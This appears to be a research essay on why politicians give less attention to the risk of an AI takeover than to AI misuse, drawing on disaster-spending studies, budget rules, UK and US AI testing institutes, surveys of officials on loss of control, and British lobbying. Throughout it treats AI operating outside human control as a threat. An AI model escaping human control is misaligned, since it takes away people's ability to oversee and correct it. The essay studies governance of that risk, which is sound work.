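Everyone in the Canadian survey knew that the bridge was in poor condition and how long each plan would last, so the survey is a good test of whether politicians will accept trouble now for a later benefit that nobody disputes. Most said they would. Anyone who argues that politicians simply cannot care about events after the next election has to explain this result.

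An AI takeover is a different kind of problem because people dispute both how likely it is and how much a given safeguard would reduce the danger. It is more like a bridge that some engineers expect to collapse and others consider sound. A council that refused to replace the bridge might be short-sighted, or it might believe the engineers who consider it sound. To find out which, researchers would need to ask each councillor how likely they thought a collapse was, as well as how they voted.

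Sheffer and colleagues list other uncertainties that affect long-term policy. Circumstances may change unexpectedly, later office-holders may have other priorities, and voters may never see the effects, so politicians are blamed for the cost but get no credit for the benefit. The hypothetical bridge largely avoids these problems because a new council is unlikely to tear it down once it is built, and voters will drive over it every day.

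All three problems are severe for safeguards against an AI takeover. AI systems may change faster than the tests designed for them. A new government can repeal a testing law or quietly stop paying the testers. If a safeguard works, no takeover happens, which is also what a sceptic would have expected without it.

The bridge study suggests that delay alone is unlikely to explain why politicians neglect the risk of an AI takeover, since they seem willing to accept five years of angry drivers for a bridge that opens after the next election. Doubt about the danger, or about getting credit for reducing it, would explain more. But the study can't show how politicians would treat an uncertain danger, and generalising from Canadian councillors to national ministers is a big step. Ministers may face closer elections and more organised opposition, and advanced AI isn't routine business for anyone,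 as roads and bridges are for a council.

Many of the people who prepare AI policy never stand for election. *Public Administrators*, the registered plan for a survey experiment in Norway, concerns the conflict unelected officials can face between serving a politician who wants quick electoral gains and following their own professional judgment about the long term. If politicians' beliefs about voters hold back long-term policy, those beliefs could also lead civil servants not to propose measures they expect a minister to reject.

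Unlike the original explanation, the revised one predicts that legislators who think voters are short-sighted will favour laws on misuse over safeguards against a takeover more strongly than colleagues who consider a takeover equally likely but think voters are less short-sighted. A survey of legislators about AI could test this with only two extra questions, one on voters' time horizons and one on the probability of a takeover.

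## What elections and budgets do to spending on prevention

The politicians who chose the sixty-year bridge didn't have to find the money or face the drivers stuck on the detour. Disaster spending in the United States is a harder test, because the money is real and voters can respond to it at the next election. Voters have rewarded presidents for help after a disaster but not for money spent beforehand. Claim 4 depends on this sort of incentive, though impatience may not be its cause.

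### Relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied about 3,100 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They combined each county's votes with records of damage from natural disasters and of federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and earthquake planning. They then checked whether the president's party did better in a county when that county had received more spending than usual, after accounting for the national swing.

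Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative, and its 95% confidence interval excludes a gain even a sixth as large as the one for relief.

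Yet preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle in the later part of their data, while preparedness spending over the two preceding cycles averaged $670 million. An extra $6.7 million would therefore have prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences also keep working after that cycle, so the total benefit is about $15 per dollar, after allowing for 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear.

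These figures are imprecise. Given the standard error, each dollar spent could save anywhere between about $1.60 and $13 in the first cycle alone, though even the low end exceeds the cost. If governments start with the most urgent projects, the next project will also be worth less than the average one.

The government's spending shifted towards relief, which voters rewarded. Before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent one cent, or five cents including grants to fire departments that were mostly about terrorism. Counties that had supported the president's party got more relief than others but no more preparedness money, which suggests that politicians knew which kind of spending wins votes. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew also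 contributed to the shift, because it focused on failures to help the victims.

If wanting re-election discourages spending on prevention, presidents who cannot stand again should spend more on it. Healy and Malhotra's spending totals allow a crude check of this, though they did not test it themselves. The table leaves out the fire grants.

| Election | Could the president stand again? | Preparedness per person | Relief per person |
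|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | No (Reagan) | $1.41 | $5.00 |
| 1992 | Yes (George H. W. Bush) | $1.00 | $7.20 |
| 1996 | Yes (Clinton) | $1.11 | $37.42 |
| 2000 | No (Clinton) | $1.59 | $34.50 |
| 2004 | Yes (George W. Bush) | $0.53 | $68.18 |

Preparedness spending averaged $1.50 per person before the 1988 and 2000 elections, when the president could not run again, and $0.88 before the other three. This fits claim 4, but five elections is a very small sample. The vice-president was his party's candidate both times, so those administrations still had a stake in the result. Including the fire grants would raise the 2004 figure to $3.55 and reverse the pattern.

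### Why prevention wins no votes

When Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, they mean that voters will not pay for protection before a disaster, not that they are impatient. They found similar effects whether they counted spending from only the year before the election or from all three years, so voters were not simply rewarding the most recent spending. This is a weak test of discounting, however, because discounting concerns future benefits and the test looked at past spending. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, so confusion about which president deserved the credit probably does not explain why voters failed to reward preparedness.

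Votes depended more on who received the money. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward a personal payment for prevention. Voters may reward relief simply because they like receiving money.

This weakens the parallel with AI. Neither a law against sexual deepfakes nor a programme that tests AI systems for signs of a possible takeover pays most voters anything. Compensation for victims of AI fraud would be closer to disaster relief. The county results therefore give a minister little reason to expect more votes from the deepfake law than from the testing programme, although voters are more likely to notice a conviction than a test that finds nothing wrong.

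Voters sometimes support prevention when a recent disaster has made the danger obvious. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64% of the vote. Support was even higher in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly affect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents surveyed in late 2006 put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked hurricane protection as their top concern, though the two questions were not quite the same.

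Hurricane Betsy led the federal government to start improving New Orleans's levees in 1965. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. The delays resemble the earlier example of the official who kept postponing a duty until too little time remained.

Prevention may also win votes if people can see it being done. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra report that the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere. They call this result only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

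The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* challenges the idea that the public prefers relief. Both findings could be right, because people may value preparedness when a researcher asks about it but not know when they vote whether the president has spent anything on it.

According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), a study in *Political Behavior* also suggests that people oppose this spending because they lack information or hold misconceptions, not because they lack experience with disasters. People in fire-prone parts of northern California and on hurricane coasts were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people who had seen few disasters. This matches the climate experiments, in which making a risk feel closer did little to raise support.

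### Doubt and impatience

Voters may reject a distant benefit because they dislike waiting or because they doubt it will arrive. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews argued in 2012 that doubt matters more. In their survey research, people gave less support to policies with later benefits largely because they were less confident that the benefits would come. In 2017 they added that people are more willing to pay for an investment if they trust the rules or the body in charge to deliver it. Sheffer and colleagues cite the 2012 research among work that questions how widespread voters' short-sightedness is.

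Doubt that a programme will last can look exactly like discounting. Suppose a voter doesn't mind waiting but thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the government will scrap a programme. The chance that it survives for ten years is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the voter values a benefit in year ten at 35% of its full value. An impatient voter with no doubts and an annual discount factor (δ) of 0.9 would value it the same.

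The two voters respond to different remedies. If an independent agency with secure funding cuts the yearly risk of cancellation to 2%, the benefit keeps 82% of its value for the doubtful voter, but still only 35% for the impatient one. A policy that brought some of its benefits sooner or delayed its costs might persuade the impatient voter. A government that mistakes doubt for impatience may therefore add a quick, visible benefit to a programme when it should make the programme harder to cancel.

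Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, tried to separate dislike of waiting from dislike of risk. The usual questions, which offer money now or more money later, tend to mix the two, so they adapted a laboratory method called convex time budgets, in which people divide a sum between an earlier and a later payment. The resulting measure of patience predicted attitudes to a local investment with delayed benefits, but not support for more complex policies aimed at the future.

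Patience may therefore matter for a problem like the Canadian bridge, where nobody disputes the benefit. With a safeguard against AI takeover, a patient person could still doubt the danger, the tests or the next government's willingness to pay for them. But Bechtel and colleagues' result does not prove that such doubt explains the difference. Political ideology could matter more than patience on complex policies, and Cohen and colleagues found that measures of time preference explain very little of people's behaviour.

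Some governments have persuaded people to pay early. Jacobs's 2011 book on long-term policymaking compares pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In 1997, for example, Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions to the public pension from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003. Workers and employers began paying more almost at once, mainly to keep the pension affordable decades later. Sheffer and colleagues summarise Jacobs as arguing that such choices are hard to explain with theories that assume extreme short-sightedness.

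Jacobs argues that governments invest like this when they feel electorally safe, expect the investment to pay off, and have institutions that stop organised groups from pushing the costs onto someone else. The Canadian reform also gave the money to a new investment board that operates at arm's length from ministers, which should reassure people who doubt that politicians will leave the money alone. But actuaries could estimate fairly well how many Canadians would retire and when. Nobody can estimate the likelihood or timing of an AI takeover as well, so even a very trustworthy institution would remove only part of the doubt.

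### Election years and longer terms

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus published a model in which governments reduce unemployment before an election and the resulting inflation comes afterwards. The strategy works because voters remember recent conditions best. Kenneth Rogoff later applied a similar idea to budgets. In his model, governments try to look competent before an election by spending on things voters can see, and public investment suffers because its results take longer to appear. Claim 4 predicts a similar pattern for prevention.

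In a 2019 meta-analysis of national budgets, Pierre Mandon and Antoine Cazals concluded that leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, but that published research exaggerates how much. Most of this research concerns total spending, taxes and deficits. A government could run a larger deficit in an election year without cutting prevention, or cut prevention by an amount too small to show up in the totals.

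Argentina has used lotteries to set the length of legislators' terms. When democracy returned in 1983, voters elected the whole lower house at once, and a lottery gave some members two-year terms and others four-year terms so that later elections could be staggered. In 2001, a similar lottery gave senators terms of two, four or six years. Because chance decided the terms, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi could compare otherwise similar politicians. They found in a 2011 paper that those with longer terms worked harder, judging by measures such as attendance, committee work and the bills they introduced.

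Dal Bó and Rossi suggest that legislative work takes time to produce results, so a politician with a longer term has more reason to start it. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a five-year term gave the official enough time to get a safeguard working before the vote. However, the Argentine legislators' higher attendance at committee meetings doesn't show that they cared more about distant harms, because they might have put the extra effort into projects that would help them at the end of four years instead of two.

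### How budgets count a loss that never happens

The US Congress funds most agencies one year at a time. The bill that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported in May, for example, covers commerce, justice and science for the fiscal year ending on 30 September 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the position in June 2026 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US government's AI testing centre. NIST was spending its fiscal 2026 money and waiting for Congress to decide on 2027, while the administration had begun work on 2028. Congress is also often late. According to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, it finished the 2026 appropriations only at the end of January, four months into the fiscal year.

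An annual budget records the cost of prevention but not the losses that prevention avoids. The minister's testing regime has a three-year lead time, so it would need money in three annual budgets before it protected anyone. At each vote, opponents could point out that it had cost money and prevented nothing yet.

Britain plans further ahead through spending reviews. The latest one set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and capital budgets until 2029–30 (Henry Royce Institute, *Spending Review 2025*, 2025). A programme can then cover its lead time without a new funding dispute every year, although parliament still approves spending annually. Spending reviews don't record avoided losses either, but ministers can use estimates of long-run benefits to argue for a programme. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) estimates that public research yields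 a long-run net benefit of £8 for every pound spent. That is an average for research of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of the value of testing AI.

When Congress considers a bill that changes taxes or benefit programmes, the Congressional Budget Office usually estimates its effect on the federal budget over ten years. The estimate leaves out losses avoided after the tenth year, and losses that would have fallen on households rather than the government. If a flood barrier saved homeowners $7 for every dollar it cost, the estimate would include only the cost.

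Some of the savings would go to the government, because it would pay less relief. Healy and Malhotra found that federal relief before the 2004 election came to 59 cents per dollar of damage. At that rate, preventing $7.37 of damage would save the Treasury about $4.30, more than four times the cost. But Congress funds much disaster relief through bills it passes afterward, and the estimate for a prevention bill generally can't include savings from a later relief bill that may never pass.

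If forecasters expected an AI takeover in eight years instead of 15, it would fall within the ten-year budget window. The budget estimate would probably still not change, because there is no agreed probability of a takeover and no figure for its cost to the federal budget. An avoided catastrophe would not appear in the accounts in either case.

### Funding for two AI institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned to give the British institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. A DSIT note describes the £240 million for the four later years as enough to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than the £66 million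 did in 2025/26.

The plan's last budget year ends in March 2030, but Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, so ministers have planned for months in which they may no longer be in office. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomes the security provided by this first multi-year research budget since 2022. However, DSIT calls its figures a guide and says it may move money away from work that doesn't deliver the expected results. A new government could also reopen the whole plan.

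CAISI's position is much less secure. The congressional agreement for 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement but gave the centre only "up to" $10 million. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve the money separately.

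For 2027 the administration asked for far more. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests an extra $16 million for the centre, which would raise its budget from $11 million to $27 million. Gates and Szakal put the total at $28 million. This was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The request is not clear evidence of concern about a distant danger, because its stated purposes include American dominance in AI and the study of Chinese models, and the safety purposes it names are cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. Still, an administration that cared only about results before the next election would have had little reason to single out a testing centre that few voters have heard of.

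NIST chose to show Congress what the money would buy by counting published evaluations of advanced models. It expects to publish eight in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029 with the increase, compared with four and five without it. This is probably the best measure available for an annual budget, because NIST cannot count disasters that didn't happen. But a report that finds nothing counts as much as one that stops a dangerous release.

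By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. By Jacobs and Matthews' argument, little of this would reassure people who doubt that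 the government will deliver on its promises.

Election cycles alone can't explain the gap between the two institutes, because politicians in both countries face regular elections, yet Britain spends about eight times as much with a far smaller economy. Different budget rules may help explain why the British institute can plan four years ahead, but they can't explain the difference in funding, because Congress could vote $80 million for a single year.

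Multi-year budgets are also harder to change when officials come to expect dangerous systems sooner. DSIT published its flat budget of £60 million a year in October 2025, and a minister who now has a shorter forecast would have to take money from another programme or reopen the settlement. Under the annual US system, the administration could ask to more than double the centre's budget in a single year, but Congress could refuse just as quickly. A testing programme needs reliable funding while it hires and trains people, as well as more money at short notice if the danger comes closer, but neither country's budget provides both.

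## What officials and voters say about AI harms and their timing

The psychological explanation depends on officials seeing an AI takeover as remote, but few researchers have asked them whether they do. The main early evidence comes from American town and county officials, and the main recent evidence comes from people who work on national security. Neither group resembles the ministers and legislators who decide on AI laws.

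### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

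Across both surveys, 83% of the officials expected AI to lead to more surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% to more misinformation, 59% to more political polarisation and 56% to a higher chance of war between great powers. So most were willing to predict harm over a period that ended almost three decades away. But a 25-year window mixes near and distant harms, and an official who predicted more misinformation may have been thinking of 2026 or of 2049. None of the 17 questions on specific effects was about an AI takeover.

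Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The specific harms that officials expected did not change significantly, which might suggest that ChatGPT increased their support for regulation for reasons other than a change in the harms they feared.

That reading is a little too simple. The estimates for jobs, democracy and misinformation all became gloomier, and they missed statistical significance only after Hatz and colleagues corrected for running many tests. Officials also became much more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% negative, but by 2023 the figures were 22% and 55%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the researchers also used that question to measure the result of a separate experiment. Still,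 a product that people could try themselves seems to have made officials more pessimistic about AI's effect over the whole century, which would be odd if they simply ignored the distant future.

These two surveys are early, and the local officials who answered them had little responsibility for AI. Most thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make any. The surveys reached different people, so they can't show whether any individual official changed their mind.

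### National security practitioners in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed a much more expert group between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior National Security Council staff.

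These people do not think of advanced AI as far away. Their median best guess for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median date for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains was 2038, though 20 of them said that would never happen.

They also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the survey's press release, wrongly gives 33% as the share of respondents who expect this.

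Their other answers suggest that many of them think AI could escape human control without killing people on a huge scale. Only 26% put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. An official who expects loss of control may therefore still think the worst kind of takeover is very unlikely.

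The most widely repeated result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. Nine of the 34 placed the risk in the same range as their limit, and the other 25 placed it above their limit. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarises the launch event, where the survey's lead author described the result as being about humans losing control. But the question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, which could include a virus that terrorists designed with AI.

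When respondents ranked the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, more than any other threat. Automated disinformation followed with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to those systems each got 39%. So even people who expected human-level AI within about six years put misuse first.

Distance in time explains this ranking poorly. The survey's examples of misuse were AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, and the worst of those are also in the future. Misuse differs from ceding agency because it involves an enemy. People who have spent their careers on hostile states and terrorists may find such a danger easier to recognise, and they tend to think of enemies when asked about threats to national security.

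### Who answered, and who paid

The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered each person $150. Of the participants, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 85% dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue. Legislators who had never thought about AI probably weren't invited, and might well have ignored an invitation.

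The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, funded the survey and was a partner in it. The institute hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its involvement is a reason to look closely at how the questions were framed and which results were publicised, though the prominence of misuse in the results suggests that the funder did not simply get the answers it might have wanted.

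Most respondents came from the executive branch. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, and 17% in Congress, including staff and support agencies. The survey is therefore good evidence that officials can see advanced AI as close, but it is a poor guide to how many elected politicians do.

Respondents thought their colleagues were behind in understanding AI. When they described the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding, they most often mentioned AI's speed. "They think they have time to act, react, and plan," one wrote. This evidence is second-hand, and specialists tend to think other people pay their field too little attention, but these specialists work alongside the officials they are describing.

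The same data could help test claim 5, that expecting advanced AI sooner makes people neglect the risk of AI takeover less. If the claim is right, respondents who expect human-level AI in 2028 should rank the loss of human agency higher than equally worried colleagues who expect it in 2040. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues aimed to describe the answers rather than explain them, so the overall figures don't show whether this is true.

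### Forecasts eighteen years apart

Officials who consult forecasters will hear very different dates. During roughly the same weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The table compares their answers, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), with those of the security practitioners.

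| Group | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI experts | The same | 2050, if it happens this century |

The forecasters' milestone requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as the human. The date is the year in which most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

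Both panel dates assume that the milestone comes before 2100, which the median expert thought was 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance that it comes by 2050 drops from 50% to about 40% (80% × 50%). By the same rough arithmetic, the chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s.

The difference in definitions probably accounts for part of the gap, because the security practitioners' milestone had no test attached and they could imagine a less capable system. But the experts' forecasts may also be too slow. In the same survey, they predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a new measurement put one of Anthropic's models at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

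Forecasts have also moved in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the prominent AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier still. A minister who had revised the budget after each change would have changed course twice in about a year, so some reluctance to act on a single forecast is sensible.

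Even the earliest of the three dates in the table, 2032, gives most politicians little electoral reason to act. Britain will hold a general election well before then, and members of the US House will face voters in both 2028 and 2030. Senators elected in November 2026 are an exception, because their seats are not up for election again until November 2032.

### Legislators who had a briefing

ControlAI, an advocacy organisation that works to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has explained the danger on a large scale to British politicians who had not thought about it. Surveys of experts cannot show how such politicians respond. ControlAI began this work in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff working on UK lawmakers. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. Ahmed (2026), in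 *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that the signatories' campaign still had more than 125 backers in late July.

The statement notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks the government for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but contains no date. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed that "we have no idea when these systems could come into play". Politicians can evidently take a public position on the danger without a forecast of when AI will become that capable, though staff may have discussed dates in the briefings.

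Signing is a limited commitment. A politician can sign without thinking extinction is likely, because the sentence about extinction reports what other people have said. Most of the signatories are not ministers, and signing did not require them to take money from other priorities. Berger wants serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails, and these aims could conflict.

lgonza and a co-author published the fullest assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. They are not independent of ControlAI, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and they offered ControlAI the chance to comment on their draft. They disclose this and invite criticism.

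A comparison of ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain ranked it among the fastest and most efficient. ControlAI gained about 94 signatures a year, while Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45. But the ranking depends on whether members of the House of Lords are counted. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year. ControlAI's Westminster signatories are split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so it recruited about 46 from the Commons in 16 months. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, a wealthy chairman and a public that already agreed with it. ControlAI had none of these, and its subject was new to most of the people it approached.

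lgonza and the co-author also report that about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. This is a striking rate for such an unusual subject. It covers only politicians who agreed to meet, however, and those who did were probably more curious about AI than those who declined. The rate says nothing about what a briefing would do for a politician who would rather not have one.

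### Unfamiliar or distant?

Some people who brief officials think the main obstacle is that nobody has told the officials about the danger. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. At least a third of the policymakers the writer had met in international forums did not know that serious people were worried.

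National legislatures seem to be further along in discussing these risks. According to the same essay, about 40 members of the US Congress, or about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay puts the doubling time at five and a half months, but growth from about five to 40 members over some three and a half years is closer to one doubling a year.

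This account could overstate or understate officials' ignorance of AI risk. CeSIA's head admits to having a stake in the conclusion, because a think tank that briefs policymakers benefits if funders believe that policymakers lack briefings. On the other hand, officials who agree to discuss AI risk presumably know more about it than those who don't, so ignorance may be more common among officials advocates haven't met.

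Part of the reason may be whom ministers meet. In the British government's disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, there were almost nine industry voices for every one from outside the industry. The disclosures don't show what ministers heard, and some AI companies do warn about extreme risks. But a company seeking a data centre or a government contract has little reason to raise those risks first.

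If politicians neglect AI takeover because they have never heard a credible case for it, an hour's briefing should change some minds even if they expect it no sooner. If they neglect it because they think it is years away, the briefing should change little unless it also persuades them that takeover will come sooner. The signatures in Britain fit the first explanation better, but they don't rule out psychological distance, because a good briefing also supplies details and examples that may make takeover feel closer whatever its date.

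ControlAI or a similar group could run a better test at little cost. It could brief all the legislators who agree to a meeting in random order, and put the same questions to those who have had the briefing and those still waiting. Both groups would have agreed to meet, so curiosity about AI could not explain a difference between their answers. Asking again six months later would show whether the effect lasted.

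Some officials know the arguments and reject them, so unfamiliarity can't be the only explanation. The CeSIA essay relays an objection from Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, who left an AI summit in Delhi with the impression that policymakers had heard about human-level AI and chosen to dismiss it. He thought people in those circles saw the idea as slightly disreputable and as a way to advance American power. More information or an earlier projected date would not necessarily overcome that distrust of the people making the argument.

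The essay also describes meetings with ministers' staff after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Officials grew more interested in cyberattacks, and some asked whether it was all hype, but they generally did not draw the conclusion about control that advocates hoped for. By contrast, the security practitioners often gave loss of control a substantial probability, having heard the arguments for it, but they still ranked misuse higher. Lack of information probably explains why many legislators have no view on takeover, but it does much less to explain the priorities of officials who have one.

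### Voters who expect extinction and prioritise something else

A politician who becomes convinced still has to consider voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a national poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

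Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make a voter only slightly more likely to treat it as a leading issue. In the sample, 27% expect extinction and 25% expect it without making AI a priority, so only about 2% do both, or roughly 7% of those who think extinction likely. Another 4% of the sample prioritise AI without expecting extinction, which is about 5% of everyone else. The published percentages are rounded, so the two rates could be somewhat closer together or further apart. Most of those who prioritise AI apparently have some other harm or benefit in mind.

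A voter can care a great deal about the third item on a list, so "don't care" is too strong. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. This is close to the psychological explanation and may be right, but the poll does not show it. Some people may say extinction is likely in order to express a general dislike of AI. Others may believe it but think no politician can prevent it, or see no difference between the parties. A voter struggling to pay the rent can reasonably put the cost of living first, whatever they expect from AI.

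Asking voters when they expect extinction would help separate these possibilities. If distance in time is the reason, people who expect it within ten years should prioritise AI far more often than people who expect it in a century. Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which earlier dates for job losses barely changed policy views, suggests the difference might be small.

In older polls, too, many people say they are worried about AI when asked about it, but few name it as a top problem unprompted. The CeSIA essay cites YouGov polls in which the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1% mentioned AI.

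Elections reward politicians for acting on opinions that change votes. In a congressional district that matches the poll and has 300,000 voters, about 81,000 would think AI will probably cause extinction, but only about 6,000 of those would also rank AI among their top two issues. Even these 6,000 may disagree about what the government should do, and many will vote for their usual party anyway. A representative can therefore expect to gain few votes by spending a year on a testing law and to lose few by ignoring the subject.

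Politicians also have some freedom because AI is a low priority for voters. A senator who supports a safeguard will probably not anger many voters, since most have no strong view of it. The pressure comes mainly from companies that would bear the costs and will study the details. Voters who agree with the senator but are thinking about other issues offer little protection against a well-organised industry.

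This could change quickly after a visible disaster. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how much Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. A politician who foresees a similar shift has a reason to prepare, because voters may later ask who ignored the warnings. But if voters treat AI as they have treated disaster relief and preparedness, a politician might do better in the next election by planning a fast, visible response to an AI disaster than by spending the same money to make one less likely. Such a response may be impossible after an AI takeover, which by definition people could not reverse.

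## What the record of AI laws and decisions shows

If psychological distance and elections shape how officials treat AI, laws against the misuse of deployed models should come first and take effect quickly, while laws on an AI takeover should be absent or slow to take effect. Recent American and European laws against sexual deepfakes fit this prediction well. However, California and New York fit it badly because, without waiting for a catastrophe, both have passed laws that address AI systems escaping human control. California's law took effect only three months after the governor signed it.

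### Two laws against sexual deepfakes

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a US federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child. Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

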